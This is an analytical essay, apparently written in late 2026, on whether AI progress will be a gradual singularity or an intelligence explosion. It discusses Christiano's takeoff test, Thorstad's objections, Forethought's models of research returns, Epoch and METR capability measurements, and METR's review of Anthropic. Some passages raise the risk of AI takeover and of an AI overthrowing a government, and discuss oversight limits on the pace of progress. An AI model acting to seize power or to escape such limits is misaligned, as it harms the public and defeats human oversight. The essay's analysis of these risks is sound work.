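Christiano stated the gradual view in a form that events could prove wrong. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to come first because he thought the world would widely use very powerful AI before it had incredibly powerful AI. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

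A takeoff can be slow in this sense and still leave people very little time. If output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, it grows eightfold in seven years.

AI Impacts applied a general form of the test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, at some point in the six thousand years before that. The Industrial Revolution counted as slow. This agrees with Hanson's fit, in which farming arrived abruptly and industry gradually, though both results depend on rough estimates of the distant past.

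In November 2026 Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. His main reason for thinking superintelligence could come so soon was that companies are automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour available for it. According to Constantin, he also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He saw "very little chance" that the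 transition would look smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

His old definition doesn't fit these expectations well. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within the following year, no complete four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast, even though Christiano is the best-known advocate of slow takeoff. Or superintelligence might arrive while output still grew at its usual rate, because factories and laws take time to change. Growth could then pass his test for slow takeoff years later, when the event that mattered was already over. World output was a convenient measure when he expected powerful AI to show up first in the economy, but it is a poor measure of an AI that could overthrow a government before it had built many factories.

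Clark's singularity is slower by this measure than Christiano's *slow* takeoff, which begins with a four-year doubling. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, as 新智元 reports it, the American economy would be growing by 15.4% a year around 2030, and at that rate it would take almost five years to double.

People who expect slower progress also expect a future far from business as usual. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that the world needs a plan on either view.

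### How a smooth trend can defeat forecasts

A shrinking prediction horizon gives people who think the singularity is gradual one reason to doubt that anyone can forecast what follows.

Suppose people can foresee the effects of AI up to five doublings ahead, when systems would be 32 times as capable as today's on some measure. If capability doubles every seven months, they can see 35 months ahead. If it doubles every four months, they can see only 20 months ahead, even though they are just as good at forecasting and the trend has no break. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, legislators at the slower pace can foresee the conditions in which it will start to apply, with eleven months to spare, but at the faster pace it takes effect four months beyond anything they could foresee.

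The figure of five doublings is an assumption, and better tools, including AI, might raise it. The horizon stays the same distance ahead of the forecaster if the doubling time is constant, but it comes closer if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, five doublings take seven and three-quarter months, and the equations reach infinity at eight. Forecasters could see almost to the end of the curve and nothing beyond it, which is close to Vinge's opaque wall.

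Uncertainty about the rate of progress also makes forecasting harder. A forecaster who can't tell whether the doubling time will be seven months or four will be unsure of next year's capability by a factor of about 2.4, and of capability in five years by a factor of 86. Mowshowitz argues that small changes in how fast things accelerate can also make a dramatic difference to when they happen. The forecaster may be right that progress will be smooth and still have very little idea how far it will have gone by a given date.

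Even a perfect forecast of the curve would leave out most of what people want to know. Clark told Gita Bhatt, the editor of the IMF's magazine, in *Bangkok* that AI systems slowly became better at coding and then, "suddenly, in about 2024", began to spread very rapidly and upend software engineering. Someone who had predicted every test score correctly would still have had to work out at which score programmers would change how they worked.

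### Whether the word still means anything

If the singularity has no first moment and people may adapt to each year of it, the word might seem to mean only "very fast change". Clark's description is open to this objection. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since around 1750. That is more than sixteen doublings by 2000, or at least a 65,000-fold increase. No reader could have kept up with more than a small fraction of them. If progress that people struggle to follow were enough to count as a singularity, the singularity would have begun long before computers.

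Defenders of the gradual view have to say more about the cause. Clark thinks AI now contributes to its own development, which separates 2026 from 1750. This also makes his claim possible to refute, since he would be wrong if AI did more and more of the research and science still moved at its old pace. But it may be too early to tell whether the singularity has *begun*, as he says, because early in a feedback loop, a process that will level off can look almost the same as one that will run away. If this one levels off, Clark will have been wrong that the singularity had begun, even if 2026 was a good year for mathematics.

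Critics also complain that gradualists choose measures that are bound to look smooth. Imagine a new industry that starts at about a millionth of the size of the old economy and doubles every month. For the first ten months it stays below a thousandth, too small to pick out in national statistics. It reaches an eighth of the old economy's size after seventeen months and equals it after twenty. Anyone who watched only total output would have seen almost nothing for a year and then an upheaval in a few months.

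The gradualist can reply that somebody who measured the new industry directly would have had most of two years' warning. This is correct, and a sudden break would give no such warning on any measure. But the warning helps only people who pick the right industry while it is still a millionth of the world economy, about the size of one medium-sized company.

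## The case against an intelligence explosion

Sceptics can agree that AI systems already help to build their successors and still expect no explosion. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, the extra help may only keep progress at its old pace. The dispute is largely about how much research AI systems add and how much more research each new improvement takes.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

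In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, both of which other sceptics deny. He objects to the growth that believers expect next. They usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as an average person, which ordinary exponential growth would be slow to produce. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it still takes twenty. Most writers who expect an explosion therefore assume faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold just before the end of month eighteen, and then becomes infinite.

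Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as the intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort. Artificial researchers may work faster than human ones, but they can't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

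Research can also stall because one part of it cannot go any faster. Suppose a project takes ten months, one of which is spent waiting for a factory to deliver new chips. If AI cuts the other nine months to nothing, the project still takes a month, so it is only ten times as fast. Speeding it up further would require a faster factory, which depends on mines, power stations and machine tools. Physics also sets limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a circuit overheats if engineers push too much energy through it.

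Thorstad's most debatable argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a chess player's odds by ten, so programs whose ratings rise linearly improve exponentially when measured by odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit with which to settle which description is right.

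Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion thin. Chalmers's only support for his proportionality thesis is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment, at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and the ability to design minds need not rise together. These criticisms are fair, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. Thorstad claims only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is physically impossible.

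### Research that is hard to automate

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a similar case in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI research becomes two, then a hundred, and eventually a thousand times as productive as it was in 2025. Lambert thinks this could happen only if researchers were limited solely by the labour of writing code and the efficiency of their computers. In his experience, they also spend much of their time exploring data, building intuitions and launching large training runs on a hunch. While working on a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of instruction-following improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this "a lucky find", and doubts that a system trained to raise a narrow score would look for such things.

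Lambert also warns against reading too much into test scores. Companies cannot honestly train a model on a test's own questions, but they can spend up to millions of dollars on new training data that looks practically identical. A score that rises sharply within a year may therefore show that companies decided to work on that task, and provide little evidence about abilities that nobody was working on.

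Some of Lambert's evidence is out of date. He asked, as many did at the time, why AI had made no discoveries despite having absorbed so much human knowledge. The mathematical results that Clark cites have since made that question outdated, but Lambert's doubts were about work where success is harder to recognise than in a proof.

Lambert also suggested watching how companies use their computing power. He expected them to pour it into research if AI research accelerated itself, and otherwise to devote a growing share to serving customers. By September 2026, according to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown had said that getting models to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, above making models that sell. This counts somewhat against Lambert, although a company's priorities show what it hopes to achieve, not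 how it uses its computing power.

A reader who expects an explosion replied under Lambert's essay that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research. In the scenario, systems that only write code make AI research about five times as fast, though the reader thought a threefold speedup more likely. The larger gains come later, from systems that beat people at every part of AI research, including the parts that rely on hunches. Unaided human researchers would need roughly five years to get from the coding systems to these. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long AI will take to learn the messy part of research. If it never does, people will remain the bottleneck and Lambert will be right.

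Other sceptics expect the delay to come after the research. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who want people to treat AI as a normal technology, argue that a new capability changes little until organisations learn to use it, which usually takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and courts, but a weaker reason to expect it in AI research, because the companies that build the systems are also their keenest users and need nobody else's permission to use them.

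### When better software pays for itself

Suppose AI does eventually learn the whole job. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the main reply to Thorstad in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They agree that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether the difficulty grows faster than the supply of researchers.

Eth and Davidson hold computing power fixed, so progress has to come from software, by which they mean everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools that people build around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers' abilities improve by enough to be worth as much as doubling their number. They can therefore count researchers or their equivalent instead of measuring intelligence.

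In the simplest example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, because the second doubling takes more papers than the first.

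A single number, r, captures the difference. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For software to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to do the work. Dividing one by the other gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

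If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth rate keeps falling.

Small differences in r matter a great deal when they compound. In each row of this table, the first doubling takes six months.

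| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.8 times as long as the last | 26.8 months | 29.7 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.76 | 1.25 times as long as the last | 16.6 years | 171 years |

In the top row, the doubling times are 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.84 months and so on, each 0.8 times the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as with Yudkowsky's speeding-up computers. Here that time is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

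An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to what it would be if r were 1. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell. Governments could treat AI research the same way, putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow.

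### What Moore's law shows

Thorstad's example of Moore's law looks different when both research effort and transistor counts are measured in doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of transistor counts. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give the same figure for computing power per dollar. They add that the figure covers all spending on research and development, and that thinking alone would have achieved less.

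Chips are a textbook case of ideas becoming harder to find, yet their r is far above 1. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because people supplied the research effort, and it grew only as fast as companies chose to pay for it. An explosion requires that the product do the research. We can't infer what would happen then from declining research productivity unless we know how steep the decline is.

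Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom has the same difficulty. Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposed that machines had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months while human effort stayed roughly constant, which means recalcitrance must have halved each time capacity doubled. Once the machines supply the design effort themselves, the rate of progress is proportional to the square of their intelligence, which then reaches infinity at a finite date.

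Thorstad is right that effort was not constant. It rose eighteen-fold while transistor counts rose about three-million-fold. But correcting for this only lowers the power from 2 to about 1.8, which is still high enough for a runaway curve. His objection succeeds only if intelligence also grows much more slowly than transistor counts, and to show that, he relies on the comparison with chess ratings and similar scores.

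### Where the infinite value comes from

Nobody in this debate expects software progress to become infinite. In the 30-month example, the fortieth doubling would take about 44 minutes, while training a leading model currently takes about three months. The curve would therefore require a pace that no company could match long before it became vertical.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time from one AI system to its successor the generation time. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it stays fixed, capability remains finite at every date, however large each improvement is. Ord therefore thinks that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

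This matters less to people living through the change than it may seem. Suppose that no doubling in the 30-month example can take less than a month. The first nine doublings happen almost exactly as before and end after 26 months, when software is 512 times as good. From then on it doubles every month. This growth is exponential and never reaches an infinite value, but it still improves software 4,096-fold every year.

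Software efficiency also has a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching such limits, which is about forty doublings. They suppose that developers train the first AI at the level of top human experts with 10^29 operations. A person learns with perhaps 10^24, so matching human learning efficiency would take a 100,000-fold improvement, and they guess that another ten-million-fold improvement is possible beyond that. Thorstad is right that physical limits must eventually stop the process, but if they are that far away, they leave room for a great deal of growth first.

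### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for several fields, and Eth and Davidson rely heavily on its results. For image recognition, Epoch measured how much the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard fell each year, and used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

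Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably between 1 and 4. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing, because past researchers had a growing supply of it for experiments. Since the lower range includes 1, they called an explosion "at least decently likely" and said that nobody could be confident either way.

A few months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted Epoch's figure for image recognition step by step and arrived at a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

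| Starting point and adjustments | r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Further gains after training, from fine-tuning, prompting and added tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software matures | 1.2 |

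Most of these steps involve judgements that affect the answer. The first adjustment doubles r because Davidson and Houlden think that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the research workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Rejecting both upward adjustments but keeping the next two downward ones would give 0.6, well below the threshold, while accepting the upward adjustments and none of the downward ones would give 4. Davidson and Houlden have made the disagreement easier to locate, but it would be a mistake to treat their figure of 1.2 as a measurement.

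Their full model also makes the acceleration gentler than the simple formula does, because it accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and for extra researchers being less useful when everyone shares a fixed supply of computers. At their median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simple formula. They also assume that r falls steadily and reaches zero when software hits its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

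Even so, they give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. The main reason is that progress would jump in speed when AI took over the research, so it wouldn't have to accelerate much after that to be extraordinary. They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software would then improve about eight times as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from two to 32.

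A sceptic could therefore be right about r and still wrong about what the following year would be like. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about thirty times as good within a year. They compare this very roughly to the current annual rate of AI progress from all sources, including new hardware. But this improvement would happen with no new chips, and the systems being improved would already be able to do all the work of AI researchers.

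Forethought's estimates are also much more modest than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, and the two sides largely agree on the most extreme versions of the explosion. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in a single year unless someone finds a radically new way to build AI. Davidson and colleagues think a transition to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom took seriously, now looks very unlikely.

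### Experiments and training runs

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is most serious for experiments. A million AI researchers may have a million ideas, but they have to share the same chips to test them. Epoch's data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress it credits to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can always partly make up for scarce computing power. In their model, 900 times as much thinking makes software progress about fifteen times as fast. Another hundredfold increase in the number of researchers would make it roughly four times as fast again, and adding researchers never stops helping. Under a strict bottleneck, where a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the pace could never rise more than tenfold, however many researchers the company added. The two assumptions give similar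 answers when AI first takes over the research, but very different ones later, when the feedback is supposed to accelerate progress.

The bottleneck may not be strict. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems with plenty of time to think could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. *AI 2027* cites interviews in which researchers guessed that they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. None of this has been tried on the scale that matters, and people who have always had more chips every year may not be good at predicting how they would work with fewer.

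Training time is a separate obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI can build only a slightly better one, and every generation needs months of training, AI can't improve quickly. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, if training becomes thirty times as efficient, a company could give its next model ten times as much effective training and still cut a two-month run to twenty days. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better prompts, better tools or a short period of fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they admit that these workarounds might all fail.

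### Software, chips and factories

If better software alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, AI might also improve the hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots mine the raw materials and build the factories needed to make the chips. They expect companies to automate these jobs in that order, because software research happens entirely on computers and chip-making involves the widest range of physical work. An explosion could need only the first loop, the first two, or all three.

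| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models: months | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Producing new chips: many months | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building new factories: years | about 90% | 10^23 |

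These odds leave out wars, regulation and anything else people might do to slow the process. They rise from one row to the next because each larger explosion removes a bottleneck that could stop a smaller one. Thorstad's factory is an obstacle for software research, but in a full-stack explosion AI builds the factory. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build new ones, which by itself gives exponential growth. Any improvement in their design then makes growth faster than exponential, unless scarce raw materials hold it back.

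A more complete feedback loop starts more slowly. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which neither software nor chip design can sustain acceleration, so it depends on building factories. AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up over the years, and eventually becomes extremely fast. This is much closer to the gradual singularity that Clark and Altman describe than to Yudkowsky's scenario of weeks or hours. Even a successful argument against a software explosion may therefore not rule out a gradual singularity.

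The type of explosion also affects who would control it. A software explosion could concentrate power in one country, most likely the United States, or even in a single company, because the leader would need only the chips it already has. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and heavy industry, so it would probably involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states.

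### What to measure

The futurist Ramez Naam is usually optimistic about technology, and he expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other field. But he calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength here means roughly what k meant in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a hundred improvements would lead to only 11 to 25 more before the process died out. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

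Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, which Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* describes as a recently formed group of economists that includes Tom Cunningham of METR. Yet two METR researchers who had worked on the group's paper wrote in a July 2026 summary that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They had considered shortages of data, computing power and experiments as possible brakes, along with the possibility that AI gets better at research without getting much better at anything else, but they did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming (METR, 2026).

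People can reach such different conclusions with related models because the models leave the most important quantity open. The METR researchers say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. Naam's data also come from a period when people still did part of the work. If the human part holds research back, the loop could look weak until AI takes over that part, and then become much stronger.

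Faster progress alone would not show whether full automation could set off an intelligence explosion. When software and effort both grow steadily, r is the doubling time of total research effort divided by the doubling time of software. Suppose a company's software doubles every six months. If total effort doubles every nine months, r is 1.5, and full automation could set off an explosion. If effort instead doubles every four months, because the company is adding AI researchers faster than outsiders realise, r is 0.67 and the process would fizzle. The company would publish the same test results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, outsiders need to know how much human work, AI work and computing power went into each improvement.

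Companies have begun to publish some of this. METR says the documents released with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 contain useful data on how AI affects AI research, and the economists' paper lists what else they would like to see. Eth and Davidson want companies to keep measuring how quickly their software improves and to share the results with outsiders they trust. They also want companies to track how much more their staff get done with AI. They would have each company commit in advance to a maximum pace of software progress, for instance five times the recent pace, and not exceed it without strong security and outside supervision.

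Ordinary records are least useful for predicting what would happen if researchers multiplied while computing power stayed fixed, because companies have been increasing both. A company could test this by giving several teams the same problems and the same number of chips, but giving some of them ten times as many AI researchers. If the larger teams kept finding improvements faster, and adding still more researchers kept helping, Davidson and Houlden's assumption would look sound. If the benefit stopped after the first increase, Thorstad's bottleneck would be real, and an explosion would require more chips.

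## How fast AI has been improving, 2024 to 2026

Most figures for the pace of AI progress come from METR's time horizon and the capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Both show progress speeding up since 2024. In November 2026, METR published an estimate, made from inside Anthropic, of how much of the recent speed-up is due to AI itself.

### Tasks timed by people

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts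 as a two-hour task. METR then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

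A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so two hours is closer to what a new employee would need than an experienced one. A computer can also check whether each task was done correctly, which is not true of most jobs.

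### Shrinking doubling times

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which left the average doubling time for the whole period almost unchanged at 196 days. The pace changed during that period, however. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), gave separate figures for 2024 and for the first part of 2025. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at tenfold a year. The most recent figure, a doubling every four months, comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

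| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| Estimate from early 2026 | 110 days | 10-fold | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Figure reported in November 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | Newsroom America |

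The last two figures are too rough to show that progress slowed during 2026.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since some tasks had only a few successful attempts and others had none. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect it. An error that grew with the length of the task would matter more. If METR used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon has grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

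However, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the statistician William Fithian, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress in the years when the leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the fast growth since April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

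By early 2026, METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models precisely. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra described the problem that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, which would be a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with almost no progress or with nearly four doublings. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks is unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, has much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended.

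### One score from many tests

The capabilities index avoids this ceiling by joining tests of different difficulty, so that developers can add a harder test when models master an old one. It relies on item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI applied to mathematics tests, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

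1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, a model one unit better has 73%, and a model two units better has 88%. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to score a model from any subset of the tests. On the resulting scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

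A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If the index starts to rise twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should halve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests which of eight curves best predicts progress on each of four measures of AI capability. The curves include a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact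 rate of growth.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. The test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. One more degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is as large as a rise from 140 to 150. If developers happen to add tests to the index on which models are about to improve quickly, the index will rise faster even if the models' general ability doesn't.

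### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small team from METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

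METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the growth in scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, these scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

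The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other choices gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the faster growth began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

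Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public evidence gives fair support to the claim that Anthropic sped up. The 80% figure is closer to expert testimony, from people who saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

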